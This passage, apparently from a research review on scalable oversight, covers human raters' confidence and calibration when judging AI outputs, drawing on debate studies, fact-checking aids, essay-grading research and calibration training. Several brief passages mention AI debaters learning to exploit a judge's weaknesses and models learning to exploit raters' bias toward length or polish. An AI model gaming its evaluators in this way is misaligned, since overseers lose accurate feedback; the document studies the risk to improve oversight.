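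Simpler forms of debate have also failed to make human judges more accurate, according to Carro and colleagues' summary of two experiments that Parrish and colleagues published in 2022. Both experiments used QuALITY questions, one with a single turn of debate and the other with two. The AI judges tested by Khan and colleagues did no better with up to six rounds than with one or two, even though extra rounds give a debater time to answer a lie. The quality of the evidence that judges see may matter more than the length of the debate.

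The effective samples are smaller than the session counts, because repeated judgements by one person or about one question are not independent. The 896 COVID-19 sessions came from 68 people, and the 953 judgements of GPT-4-Turbo covered only 47 questions. This is a particular problem for calibration at high confidence, where a few misleading questions or rash judges can produce most of the errors.

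The advisors in all four experiments were people or models that had not been trained with rewards for persuading these judges, and such training could change the results. Carro and colleagues describe an experiment in which Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters with a weaker language model as judge. Accuracy on mathematical problems rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. They also cite Kenton and colleagues (2026), who found that training through debate led to less exploitation of the reward than standard training on AI feedback. Debaters trained against people could learn which features of an argument make a person feel certain. The judges' most confident verdicts would then be the first to become unreliable, and a correction based on judges' responses to earlier debaters would no longer be accurate.

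## Confidence after raters check an answer themselves or with AI help

Most raters have no second advisor to point out false claims, so they have to check an answer themselves by searching the web, questioning the model or asking another AI system for help. They are usually more confident afterward. That added confidence is justified only if the check would probably have had a different result for a wrong answer, and often the result would have been the same.

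### Checking a model that is usually right

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two studies with evaluators who knew that the model was usually, but not always, right. This is closer to ordinary rating work than consultancy is, where the advisor is wrong half the time. The model was right on 75% of the questions, so an evaluator who accepted every answer with 75% confidence would have scored 75% and been perfectly calibrated.

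Study 1 had 192 participants from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. Each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They entered a probability before and after questioning the model in a chat window. They could not use outside sources, but the instructions described ways to test the model, such as restarting the conversation and asking again to see if the answer changed. Half the participants also read arguments the model had written for both options.

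Accuracy rose from 55% before the chat to 71% after it, still significantly below the 75% participants would have scored by always accepting the model's answer. Each participant got exactly one question that the model had answered wrongly when the researchers tested it, and 72 of the 192 (37.5%) answered that question correctly. They must therefore have got about 18% of the questions the model had answered correctly wrong. Because there were three times as many of these questions, participants lost more by rejecting right answers than they gained by catching wrong ones.

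Even the 37.5% overstates how well people detected errors. In 20 of the 72 cases where they detected one, the model's replies during the chat supported the right answer. In 40 cases, about a fifth of all the wrong answers, participants drew out contradictions or pieced together the right answer from the model's replies. The errors would have been harder to detect if the model had contradicted itself less often.

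Participants moved towards the model's answer whether or not it was right. The average shift was large enough to take someone from 50% to 82% confidence in a right answer, and from 50% to 69% in a wrong one. People who had read arguments for both options moved less, and they were more accurate when the model was wrong. But their overall accuracy was not significantly better, and their Brier score was worse (0.376 against 0.329). Recchia and colleagues don't give the scale of these scores, so only the comparison is informative. They say people who hadn't read the arguments scored better because they trusted the model more, and it was usually right. That trust would have worsened their score on questions the model mostly got wrong.

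Study 2 gave people much more opportunity to check GPT-4's answers. Over several weeks, 106 Upwork freelancers each answered 48 questions on the same subjects, except that surgery replaced general medicine. For each question, they entered a probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and entered a second probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and entered a final probability. Half of the participants also received six questions written by GPT-4 that they could research to test its answer.

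Each person did roughly 16 hours of research and was still no more accurate than the model. The group with the research questions scored 73% and the group without them 74%. People in both groups were more confident in the model's answer after their research than before, even when the answer was wrong. This also happened among the 39 people in the second wave of the study, who earned $15 for every correct answer.

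The research had some value, because participants moved further towards the model's answer when it was right. The average log-odds they gave to the correct option also rose during the research. But this measure, like the truth-aligned shift in the COVID-19 experiment, can rise without calibration improving. Someone who entered 99% for the model's answer every time would have averaged 2.3, higher than the 1.31 that the group without research questions averaged at the end.

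Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing the model's answers. They scored 73% on average, but their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points compared with 4 to 6 in the main groups. Two of them scored about 90%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the model's answers. Seeing those answers may have pulled everyone towards 75%, helping weak researchers and holding back strong ones. This is little more than a guess, because the group had only ten people and they were not randomly assigned.

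### Why a successful check may prove little

A wrong answer usually contains many true statements. For example, an answer to a question on evidence law might state the hearsay rule correctly and then misapply it. A rater who looks up the rule finds it stated accurately and trusts the conclusion more. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people in Study 2 became more confident in the final answer whenever they found support for any part of it. The researchers may have encouraged this in the first wave by telling people who finished early to spend the remaining time verifying the answer's specific claims. They dropped that instruction in the second wave, but confidence in wrong answers still rose.

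Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a successful check should raise confidence:

odds after = odds before × P(check succeeds if the answer is right) / P(check succeeds if the answer is wrong)

Suppose a rater is initially 75% confident that an answer is right, which is odds of 3 to 1. A typical claim checks out 95% of the time in right answers and 85% of the time in wrong ones (these figures are invented). One successful check should raise the rater's confidence only to 77%, and three independent ones to 81%. But if the rater assumes that claims in wrong answers check out only half the time, three successful checks will raise their confidence to 95% instead of 81%, making them overconfident even though they found nothing false.

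A failed check is much more informative. With the same figures, one failure should lower confidence from 75% to 50%. The most useful claims to check are therefore those most likely to be false if the conclusion is wrong. A search that starts from the model's answer tends to be poor at exposing errors, because the rater takes the search terms from the answer and may stop at the first page that agrees with it. If they would have found such a page whether or not the answer was right, the two probabilities in the formula are equal and their confidence shouldn't change.

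Spending more effort on checking an answer can worsen raters' calibration if they treat the time spent as evidence that their judgment is right. In an experiment by Wen and colleagues, raters worked slightly longer on programs a model wrote after RLHF than on those written before it, and still made more mistakes.

### Search results, evidence and verdicts

If the model's conclusion influences the search, one remedy is to hide the conclusion and show only what the model found. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). They asked Prolific workers whether sentences from the chatbot Gemini were accurate, and built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. Its confidence was the share of its repeated attempts that reached the same verdict. Each group of about 72 workers saw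 different parts of the fact-checker's output.

The main comparison covers 280 sentences on which the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or lower. Its verdicts on these were right only 60.5% of the time, so people had a good chance of improving on them.

| What workers saw | Accuracy overall | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
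| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The last figure can be calculated from the others in its row. Showing workers only the quotations improved their accuracy when the AI was right and didn't reduce it when the AI was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts made workers follow it in both cases, so the gap in their accuracy between the two cases grew from 10 points to about 40.

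Showing workers the AI's confidence did not stop them from relying on its wrong verdicts. For these sentences, the displayed confidence meant that the AI was little better than a coin flip, and workers had been told how to interpret the number. Even so, when the AI was wrong, workers who saw its verdict and confidence did worse than unaided workers, whether or not they also saw its reasoning. Offering workers double pay for reaching 80% accuracy didn't reduce their reliance on wrong verdicts either.

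Workers took longer with every kind of help. They took longest with only the raw search results, which left their accuracy almost unchanged at 68.7%. The AI's selection of quotations therefore seems to have helped, even though its conclusions did not.

In a later round, when many of the workers had more practice, unaided accuracy on the same sentences had risen to 74.1%. Quotations no longer helped significantly, and showing workers the full output with confidence lowered accuracy to 70.0%.

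People can improve the accuracy of a model that is more accurate than they are if they judge only the cases where it is unsure. The AI fact-checker alone was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences. Replacing its least confident verdicts with the majority vote of unaided workers raised this to 89.3%, and using workers who had seen quotations raised it to 91.3%. However, Jain and colleagues chose the confidence threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain may be somewhat smaller on new sentences.

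### Suggested answers, subtasks and critiques

Other kinds of help are designed to keep raters thinking without hiding the model's answers. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on tasks such as spotting deception and unsafe plans. One kind of help showed raters up to three possible answers with reasons, in random order and without the model's confidence. Another split the question into subtasks, filled in the answers the model was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

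| Share of questions the majority of raters got right | Unaided | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Several suggested answers, all questions | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Several suggested answers, model wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Subtasks, all questions | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Subtasks, model wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but raters corrected far fewer of the model's errors. On one set of detailed unsafe plans, raters missed 10.3% without help, 18.8% with suggested answers and 15.1% with subtasks. Seeing alternative answers rarely helped when the model's top answer was wrong. On one deception test, when the list included both that wrong answer and the right one, only 11% of raters who picked a listed answer chose the right one.

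The raters who worked through subtasks also reported higher confidence. This matters when a developer uses confidence to decide whose answer to keep. Shi and colleagues tried a rule that kept the model's answer unless the rater's recalibrated confidence was higher than the model's. Under this rule, raters' answers replaced the model's more often when raters had worked through subtasks, but the combined answers were 0.5 points less accurate than with unaided raters, a difference that could be due to chance. In one dataset, the model had filled in 96% of the subtasks, so raters were mostly reviewing its work, which may have felt like solving the problem themselves.

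These comparisons are observational, so some of the differences may have causes other than the help. In an earlier experiment that found a milder effect, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), raters saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers on questions where it was unsure. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the model was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong. The smaller rise could be due to chance, but the suggestions did no measurable harm. Raters had little accuracy to lose on these questions, since they got only 28.4% right overall without help.

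Unaided confidence isn't a high standard for comparison. On a larger set of questions, Xu and colleagues found that the majority answers of unaided raters had an expected calibration error of 0.158 and a Brier score of 0.253, slightly worse than the 0.25 that always entering 50% would have scored.

Checks that a model proposes can fail to address the question the rater has to answer. Some questions in the same experiment were about whether an AI assistant was behaving deceptively in a conversation. When GPT-5-mini split these into subtasks, it produced questions about the topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and none about the assistant's behaviour. A rater could have answered every subtask correctly without considering whether the assistant was deceptive.

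The research questions in Study 2 by Recchia and colleagues had a similar weakness. Like a critique, they pointed people to possible faults in an answer. For the 12 answers that were wrong, experts thought only 28 of the 72 research questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. People who received research questions gained just as much confidence in wrong answers as people who didn't, but less confidence in right ones.

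AI-written critiques carry the same risk of false alarms, because a model that searches for more faults may also report more that don't exist. According to Jain and colleagues, a 2024 study found this trade-off in CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that criticises other models' outputs. CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. A rater who can't tell an invented fault from a real one may confidently reject a correct answer.

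### When checking improved both accuracy and calibration

An early experiment at Anthropic measured people's calibration with and without a language model's help, and found that the help had opposite effects on two tasks. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had people answer four-option multiple-choice questions, either alone or while chatting with a model. One task used exam questions from MMLU, which covers many school and professional subjects, and allowed no outside sources. The other used questions about stories from QuALITY and gave people only five minutes to search the text.

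| Task | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions, alone | 57.2% | 54% | 6 points |
| Exam questions, with the model | 75.4% | 80% | 12 points |
| Stories, alone | 48.6% | 38% | 17 points |
| Stories, with the model | 76.8% | 75% | 7 points |

With the model's help, people's accuracy rose on both tasks, to about 10 points above the model's own best score. On the exam questions, their confidence rose faster than their accuracy, and calibration error doubled. On the stories, calibration error fell by more than half. Much of that improvement came from correcting underconfidence, since people working alone had been about 10 points less confident than they should have been. The model would have raised their confidence whether or not they had been underconfident.

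People could also check the model's answers against the story. Many asked it for a quotation that contained the answer, then looked for the passage in the text. If it only paraphrased, they could search for a distinctive word it had used. These checks had a fair chance of exposing a wrong answer. On the exam questions, people could only compare the model's statements with each other and with what they already knew, and they sometimes accepted false claims that sounded plausible. When the researchers combined four people's answers to each exam question, weighted by confidence, the combined answer reached maximum confidence on 84 of the 100 questions, but only 81% of those 84 answers were right.

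The results come from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth person from each group for scoring far above the others without help. They also showed participants the right answer after every question. Most raters never get this feedback, and it may have limited participants' confidence.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data to find out why these people had beaten the model when their own participants hadn't. On the exam questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. The gap was larger in a second dataset (3.6 against 5.8). On the stories, the number of messages made no difference. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the exam questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. This strategy would score higher than the person or the model alone, even if nobody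 detected any of the model's errors, but the advantage would shrink as models came to know everything the raters knew.

The message counts fit that explanation but don't prove it, because harder questions probably led to both longer conversations and more mistakes, whatever strategy people used. Study 1 offers stronger support, since people started out knowing very little about the subjects and did worse than the model.

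Participants in Study 2 had the entire web, so access to independent sources can't fully explain why some checking works and some doesn't. They were researching law, surgery and Lojban, where a non-expert can find the relevant page and still not see what it implies. A passage in a story is much easier to interpret. The participants had also read the model's argument before they began, whereas the fact-checkers who benefited from quotations never saw a verdict. But hiding the verdict may not be enough for good calibration, because in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, described earlier, people who checked claims against retrieved passages were still too confident when they were wrong.

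A direct test would compare the confidence of raters who see the same evidence with and without a verdict. Jain and colleagues asked for a confidence rating with every judgement but did not analyse these ratings, so the data for such a test may already exist.

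## What essay grading shows

Examination boards and testing companies have paid people to grade essays for decades, and they routinely compare the graders' scores with experts' reference scores. Graders have much the same difficulty as raters of AI outputs, because they have to judge what a text says without letting its length or polish sway them. Researchers know a lot about how accurately graders do this and what causes their errors, but much less about graders' confidence, which few have studied.

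In essay grading, "calibration" usually means bringing graders' scores into line with reference scores. It doesn't measure how sure graders are, so one who makes no systematic errors can still be badly overconfident. Braun (1986), in *Calibration of Essay Readers*, used the word for a statistical correction. In an experiment during live scoring, Braun estimated how much various sources of variation contributed to unreliable scores, then adjusted the raw scores to remove the systematic ones. This appeared more cost-effective than having more people read each paper.

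### How large-scale scoring works

*Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (Palermo, 2022) describes the scoring of an English test that about 1.7 million American schoolchildren took in 2017. The raters all had university degrees. They studied the scoring rubric and example responses at every score level. After practising with feedback, they took a certification test in which they had to match the experts' scores on at least seven of ten responses. They had two attempts, and failed an attempt if any score was two points out.

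The checks continued during live scoring. About 5% of the responses were gold items, which experts had already scored and raters couldn't distinguish from the rest. A second rater independently scored 15% of responses. Supervisors used both checks to decide whose work to reread.

Palermo analysed 644,670 scores that 1,329 raters gave to the hidden gold items. These were short written answers worth 0, 1 or 2 points, not full essays. The scores differed from the experts' by 0.15 points on average, and the published mean and standard deviation imply that about 86% matched exactly.

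Accuracy depended much more on the response than on the rater. Differences between responses accounted for 22% of the variation in accuracy, while differences between raters and between test questions accounted for about 3% each. Most of the remaining variation has no identified cause and includes both careless slips and cases where a particular rater misread a particular response. Experience, education and a current teaching job made no difference, and raters who had done better on the certification test were only slightly more accurate afterwards. Palermo suggests that training and monitoring had reduced the differences between raters, so unscreened crowdworkers would probably differ more.

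Choosing better raters would therefore have removed few of these errors. Confidence ratings would be useful here only if they identified the individual responses that a rater had probably misjudged. Raters were less accurate on responses with more varied sentences, more sophisticated vocabulary and closer links between ideas, all of which language models produce easily. But the measured features explained only 13% of the differences in accuracy between responses, so a rater who knew about them would still miss most of the difficult cases.

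### What a reference score is worth

Essays have no answer key. In *Beyond the Gold Standard in Analytic Automated Essay Scoring*, Gaudeau (2025) argues that some disagreements between graders are legitimate, because no rubric can cover everything a writer might do. Averaging the graders' scores hides these disagreements. Scores of 3, 3 and 3 give the same reference score as 1, 3 and 5, but in the second case a new grader should be much less sure of matching another expert.

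Disagreement between experts also limits how confident a grader should be. *Do teachers spot AI?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) used essays that secondary-school students in Germany and Switzerland had written for a task from TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. The essays came from a collection that professional raters had scored from 0 to 5. Two raters gave exactly the same score 62.5% of the time.

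Suppose, for simplicity, that experts always split between two neighbouring scores in the same proportion. An agreement rate of 62.5% then implies a three-to-one split, since 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. Even an ideal grader who always gave the more popular score would match any one expert only 75% of the time. A grader who was 90% sure of an exact match would therefore be overconfident, but could reasonably be 90% sure of coming within a point. Researchers who ask graders how confident they are need to specify what counts as correct.

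### Length, spelling and vocabulary

Experts' scores are closely related to essay length. Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?*, analysed 2,389 essays from the same collection. Students' background and English ability explained 38% of the variation in scores, and adding word count raised this to 62%. Length may partly be a fair sign of quality, because developing an argument takes space and the students had only 30 minutes. The ability measures were also incomplete, so some of the effect of length could reflect skills they missed.

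In another experiment from the same paper, 84 trainee teachers scored essays chosen so that length was unrelated to the experts' scores. The trainees gave higher scores to shorter essays, especially among the weak ones. Among essays the experts had scored 2, the trainees gave short ones an average of 2.33 and long ones 1.49.

Compared with the experts, the trainees were biased against length. But if the experts had rewarded length for its own sake, a long essay they scored 2 was probably worse in other ways than a short one with the same score, and the trainees would have been right to mark it lower. Fleckenstein and colleagues consider this explanation but find it implausible that novices were less biased than highly trained professionals. The experiment can't settle the question because the experts' scores were its only measure of quality. A biased reference score can make a grader look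 overconfident.

Graders also let one quality of a text affect their scores for its other qualities, which psychologists call a halo effect. In *Pursuing fair writing assessment*, Trüb, Lohmann and colleagues (2026) had 200 trainee teachers score short English stories by Swiss sixth-graders on nine criteria, then compared their scores with those of experts. Vocabulary and spelling each affected the scores for seven of the other eight criteria.

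The trainees seemed reasonably good at judging grammar, since their scores correlated at 0.50 with the experts'. But when the analysis included all nine criteria, the experts' grammar score no longer significantly predicted the trainees' grammar score (coefficient 0.10). Spelling (0.27) and vocabulary (0.24) predicted it better. The trainees apparently got grammar partly right because children who spell well also tend to write grammatically. A rater can't rely on polish in the same way to judge the accuracy of an AI output if the model writes equally well when it is wrong.

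Experiments that change a text's language but not its content give stronger evidence that surface quality causes these errors. Trüb and colleagues describe a 2010 experiment by Rezaei and Lovorn that used two graduate-level texts. Graders gave high content scores to the text that had good grammar and spelling but did not cover the required content, and low content scores to the text that covered it but had many language errors. A rubric did not prevent this. In a later experiment by Jansen and colleagues, better spelling alone raised scores for supporting arguments and task completion.

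These effects may be smaller among professionals. Most of the trainees in the study by Trüb and colleagues had never assessed an English text, and the children's spelling mistakes were hard to ignore. The two experts' ratings showed no clear sign of a halo effect in statistical checks.

### How sure graders are of their judgements

Gill and Bramley (2008), in *How accurate are examiners' judgments of script quality?*, asked 11 experienced examiners how confident they were in individual judgements. The examiners read pairs of papers, with all marks removed, from A-levels, the exams that many English students take before university. The history papers consisted of essays, while the physics papers had mostly short answers. For each pair, the examiners decided which paper was better and what grade each deserved, and said whether they were not confident, fairly confident or very confident. A judgement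 counted as right if it agreed with the original marks or grades.

| Stated confidence | Better paper, history | Better paper, physics | Grade, history | Grade, physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not confident | 48.0% right | 69.6% | 23.3% | 25.3% |
| Fairly confident | 60.5% | 73.0% | 33.8% | 19.5% |
| Very confident | 74.6% | 87.9% | 52.0% | 70.4% |

The examiners' confidence helped to separate right judgements from wrong ones. When comparing history papers, they did no better than chance if they were not confident, and were right 75% of the time if they were very confident. The published figures imply a modest area under the ROC curve of roughly 0.6 for these comparisons. Keeping only the "very confident" ones would have raised accuracy from 66% to 75%, but discarded about half of them. In physics, the lower part of the scale was almost useless, since examiners were about as accurate when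 not confident as when fairly confident.

"Very confident" doesn't stand for any particular probability, so these results can't show how well calibrated the examiners were. Still, when they were very confident, they were right about only 52% of history grades, which looks like overconfidence. Some of the errors have other explanations, though. The examiners didn't know that every paper had originally earned an A, B or C, and they often graded too low. Exam boards also set grade boundaries partly from statistics these examiners never saw.

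The original history marks may have been unreliable too. Examiners picked the better paper in 75% of pairs that were four marks apart but in only 60% of pairs that were twelve marks apart, although the wider gap should have been easier to see. There were at most 25 pairs with the wider gap, so chance could explain the difference.

Asking graders about a whole batch of work seems less informative. Nádas and Suto (2008), in *An exploration of self-confidence and insight into marking accuracy among GCSE maths*, asked 24 markers of maths and physics papers how accurately they had marked a set of answers. Half were experienced examiners, and half were graduates who knew the subject but had never marked. The study compared confidence with accuracy at three points for each of four groups, and ten of the twelve comparisons showed no significant relationship. In the other two, more confident physics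 examiners were more accurate, while more confident physics graduates were less accurate. With only six people in each group, both results could easily be due to chance.

The maths examiners were significantly more confident than the maths graduates in their marking of the practice batch, but about equally accurate. Experience seems to have increased the examiners' confidence without noticeably improving their accuracy.

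### Teachers judging AI-written essays

Fleckenstein and colleagues (2024) asked teachers a different question, whether a student or ChatGPT had written an essay. Each teacher read a weak and a strong essay by students, and a weak and a strong essay that ChatGPT had written to the same scoring descriptions. The teachers gave their confidence as a probability from 50% (a guess) to 100%.

Teachers were badly overconfident in both of the paper's experiments. In one, 89 trainees were right 49% of the time, with an average confidence of 77%. In the other, 200 teachers, most of them currently teaching, were right 55% of the time, with an average confidence of 80%.

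| Teacher's verdict | Judgements | Share right | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak essay, written by a student | 344 | 48% | 83% |
| Weak essay, written by AI | 56 | 39% | 74% |
| Strong essay, written by a student | 197 | 64% | 80% |
| Strong essay, written by AI | 203 | 64% | 77% |

The teachers were most confident when they attributed a weak essay to a student, and those judgments were right less than half the time. Overall, their mean confidence was 79% when they were right and 81% when they were wrong, so it didn't help identify their mistakes. Fleckenstein and colleagues suggest that teachers may not have imagined that AI could write badly on request. TESOL's *(How) Can I Tell If ChatGPT Wrote My Students’ Assignments?*, an article for language teachers, similarly notes that teachers tend to treat errors as a sign of a student writer. This cue is sensible unless someone has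 prompted a model to write like a weak student.

The size and even the direction of the miscalibration depend on the share of essays written by AI. In this study it was half, but the experienced teachers didn't know that. If AI had written only one in ten and teachers had responded to each kind of essay in the same way, they would have been correct for 89% of the weak essays they attributed to students, and their 83% confidence would have been slightly too low. But they would have been correct for only 16% of the strong essays they attributed to AI, with 77% confidence. Raters of AI outputs have a similar problem when they don't know how often a model is wrong.

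Teachers did better when they could compare two essays. UC San Diego's *ChatGPT Tricks Teachers* describes an experiment in which high-school teachers saw a student's essay beside one by ChatGPT and had to pick out the chatbot's. They were right about 70% of the time, but less often when the student's essay was particularly well written. Confident people were no more accurate than unsure ones.

The experienced teachers in the 2024 paper also scored the essays' quality. On a seven-point scale, they gave ChatGPT's strong essay about 1.2 points more than the strong student essays, although all were meant to be of similar quality. Whether they thought AI had written an essay made no significant difference to their scores. However, both experiments used the same two ChatGPT essays and no other AI writing. The strong one may simply have been better than the student essays, and results from two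 essays by a 2023 model are a poor guide to current models.

### How far the comparison holds

No study described here asked graders for the probability that their score was right. Gill and Bramley came closest, asking 11 examiners to rate their confidence on a three-point scale. The experiments with ChatGPT essays did ask for probabilities, but about who wrote an essay, and a teacher who can't tell that may still know how good the essay is. Essay grading therefore provides good evidence that length and polish distort judgements, but only weak evidence about whether graders notice the distortion.

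Essay grading is most comparable to judging AI outputs that also lack a single right answer, such as advice or summaries. For these, a rater's doubt may reflect disagreement among competent readers, and a developer who recalibrated all raters to one expert's scores would treat that disagreement as error. The comparison is weaker for factual answers and programs. Raters can often verify these, whereas graders can't verify an essay's quality, but a single false statement can also make an otherwise excellent answer wrong.

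Many raters of AI outputs will probably do worse than professional graders, who have a rubric, practice with feedback and supervisors who look for mistakes. Hiring people with better credentials may not close the gap, since experience and education made no difference in Palermo's data.

Essay writers also have much less opportunity than a model to learn what fools a grader. A student sits an exam a few times, while a model in training can produce thousands of outputs and learn from the reward for each. Some students do try, and critics have said that the essay section of the SAT, an American college admissions test, encouraged wordiness because longer essays tended to score higher. In the 2020 study by Fleckenstein and colleagues, longer essays tended to come from more proficient students (a correlation of 0.36), so graders had some reason to trust length. That reason disappears if a model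 learns to write at length whether or not the extra text adds anything.

Essay-scoring software may already show how a reward model could amplify human graders' preference for longer answers. Developers usually build such software, like reward models, to predict human scores. According to Fleckenstein and colleagues, one formula that used only the number of words and its square explained 53% of the variation in human scores. They also cite evidence that standard versions of e-rater, a widely used scoring program, gave length even more weight than human graders did. Training a model against such a score would reward long answers more than having the graders score every answer themselves.

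## What training and selecting raters can do

Testing companies train essay graders, test them before they start and keep out those who fail. A developer could do the same with raters of AI outputs, but should first decide what the training is for. It might make raters more accurate, make them agree with one another, or make their confidence match their accuracy, and it can do one of these without the others. If raters come to believe that long answers are usually right, they will agree more often but may become less accurate. If a rater learns to enter 65% instead of 90% confidence on hard items, their calibration may improve without any gain in accuracy.

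### Training essay graders

Raters can practice on examples that experts have already scored. Psychologists call this frame-of-reference training because it gives all raters the same standard. It is meant to improve both accuracy and agreement among raters, since raters count as accurate when they agree with the experts.

Even trained graders can drift from the standard, so testing companies repeat scoring calibration, in which graders score a set of gold essays. In *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test*, Wendler, Glazer and Cline (2019) studied how often this is necessary for an American graduate admissions test. Forty-six experienced raters each scored up to 630 essays. The effect of scoring calibration on the first day lasted at least three days of scoring, and the researchers concluded that doing it less often than daily was unlikely to reduce accuracy.

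Choi and Wolfe (2020), in *The Impact of Operational Scoring Experience and Additional Mentored Training*, found that new raters became more accurate, on average, as they scored more essays. An extra training session raised their accuracy on scoring-calibration essays by about 6%, but had a smaller effect on the essays used to monitor raters during live scoring. Selection could explain the difference, because scoring calibration kept out raters who weren't ready, with or without the extra session, so those who went on to live scoring were more alike.

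Longer tests select raters more reliably. Ricker-Pedley (2011) had 45 raters score 75 gold essays as a test, then another 100 as if in live scoring. Raters who did better on the test were also more accurate afterwards, and the link was stronger for longer tests. Luck plays a large part in short tests. The raters in Palermo's study had two attempts to match at least seven of ten expert scores. Under that rule alone, someone who matches the experts only 65% of the time would have about a 75% chance of passing.

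These studies measured raters' accuracy but not their confidence. Training like this could make calibration worse if passing a test raises raters' confidence more than the training raises their accuracy. In Nádas and Suto's study, experienced maths examiners were more confident than newcomers but about equally accurate.

### How feedback improves calibration

The best-known calibration training gave people feedback on their confidence instead of their answers. In *Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), people made 200 probability judgements per session on two-option general-knowledge questions. *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) reports that each person then received a calibration graph and several scores, and discussed them with a researcher for five to ten minutes. People's judgements improved considerably over 11 sessions,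 but almost all of the improvement came right after the first feedback. A second experiment with three sessions showed the same pattern.

The researchers told participants how their confidence compared with their results, but never the right answer to any question. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) suggest why this can work. People are right more often when they state higher probabilities, so their feelings of certainty track accuracy to some extent. The main error may lie in turning the feeling into a number. Someone who learns that they are right only 80% of the time when they say 100% can enter 80% the next time they feel that way. Learning this correction takes one lesson, which would explain why participants improved so quickly.

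Feedback on calibration has to cover many judgements to reveal overconfidence reliably. Suppose a rater is right only 70% of the time when they say they are 90% confident. In ten such judgements, they will make three mistakes on average instead of one, but about one time in seven they will make one or none, and the feedback won't show that they are overconfident. In 40 judgements, the chance that they make four mistakes or fewer, as a rater who was right 90% of the time typically might, is only about 1 in 400. A rater who used five levels of confidence equally often would need 200 judgements to have 40 at each level.

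Feedback should also come soon, before raters forget how sure they felt or persuade themselves that they had doubts all along. Kelly and Mandel note in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* that weather forecasters, racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players are exceptionally well calibrated, and all get timely feedback. Finally, feedback has to show raters how often they were right at each level of confidence, because a rater who hears about one mistake at a time can dismiss each as bad luck.

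The debate judges recruited by Michael and colleagues made few judgements, but they learned the right answer after every session so that they could correct their strategies quickly. While entering a probability, they could see the score they would get if either answer turned out to be right, and a leaderboard ranked them by average score. They were still overconfident when they entered 90% or more.

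One likely reason the judges were overconfident despite feedback is that they each judged only about 22 sessions on average, over several months. In human debates, judges who reported at least 95% confidence were wrong about one time in eight, so an individual judge may have seen only one or two such mistakes. The leaderboard gave limited help because an average score mixes accuracy with calibration, so a judge with a poor score couldn't tell whether to read more carefully or lower their confidence. Every judge received this feedback, so the experiment can't show how overconfident they would have been without it.

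Raters who never learn the right answers can be badly calibrated even if they reason perfectly. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, argue that people without such feedback can expect to be well calibrated only if they regard the events they are judging as independent. Outputs from one model usually aren't independent. Suppose a rater can't tell good answers about tax law from bad ones, and thinks a new model is equally likely to get 90% or 50% of them right. Without feedback, the rater should enter 70% for every answer. But about 90 or about 50 of the next 100 answers will be right, so the rater will look underconfident or overconfident by 20 points. If the rater learns that nine of the first ten answers were right, the odds that this is the 90% model rise to about 40 to 1, and the rater should enter 89% for the next answer.

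### How long the training lasts and where it applies

In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff retested some of their trained participants three to twelve months later on 500 questions about geography and history. They compared these participants with untrained people and with eight experts, including themselves, who had read the research on overconfidence.

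| | Untrained (12 people) | Trained (15) | Experts (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68% | 67% | 75% |
| Overconfidence | 5.7 points | −2.9 points | −6.8 points |
| Calibration error ("reliability") | 0.0118 | 0.0055 | 0.0100 |
| Answers given at 100% confidence | 22.4% | 9.6% | 7.7% |
| Share of those that were right | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Sensitivity to difficulty | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The trained group had less than half the calibration error of the untrained group, and its members were right much more often when they said they were certain. This would be valuable to a developer who acts only on the most confident judgements.

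But the trained people were no better at noticing which questions were hard. Sensitivity to difficulty is the drop in mean confidence from easy questions to hard ones, divided by the drop in accuracy. A person whose confidence fell as much as their accuracy would score 1. The trained group scored below one-third.

This made Lichtenstein and Fischhoff doubt that the training had worked as well as it seemed. People who hardly adjust their confidence to a test's difficulty will still look well calibrated if the test happens to suit their usual level of confidence. They estimated that the trained group would be best calibrated on a test with 63% correct answers, and the untrained group on one with 78%. The actual test, at about 67%, was much closer to the trained group's ideal and about as difficult as their training had been. The original training also had only a modest effect on several related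 tasks, and none on two others.

Stone and Opel tested whether calibration and discrimination need different kinds of training. They showed 84 psychology students slides of artworks and asked for the probability that each work came from the later of two periods. Some students received their calibration graphs with brief personal advice between two rounds of 100 slides, while others heard a half-hour lecture on art history. A control group did an unrelated task. The table gives each group's results in both rounds.

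| | Accuracy | Overconfidence | Discrimination ("resolution") |
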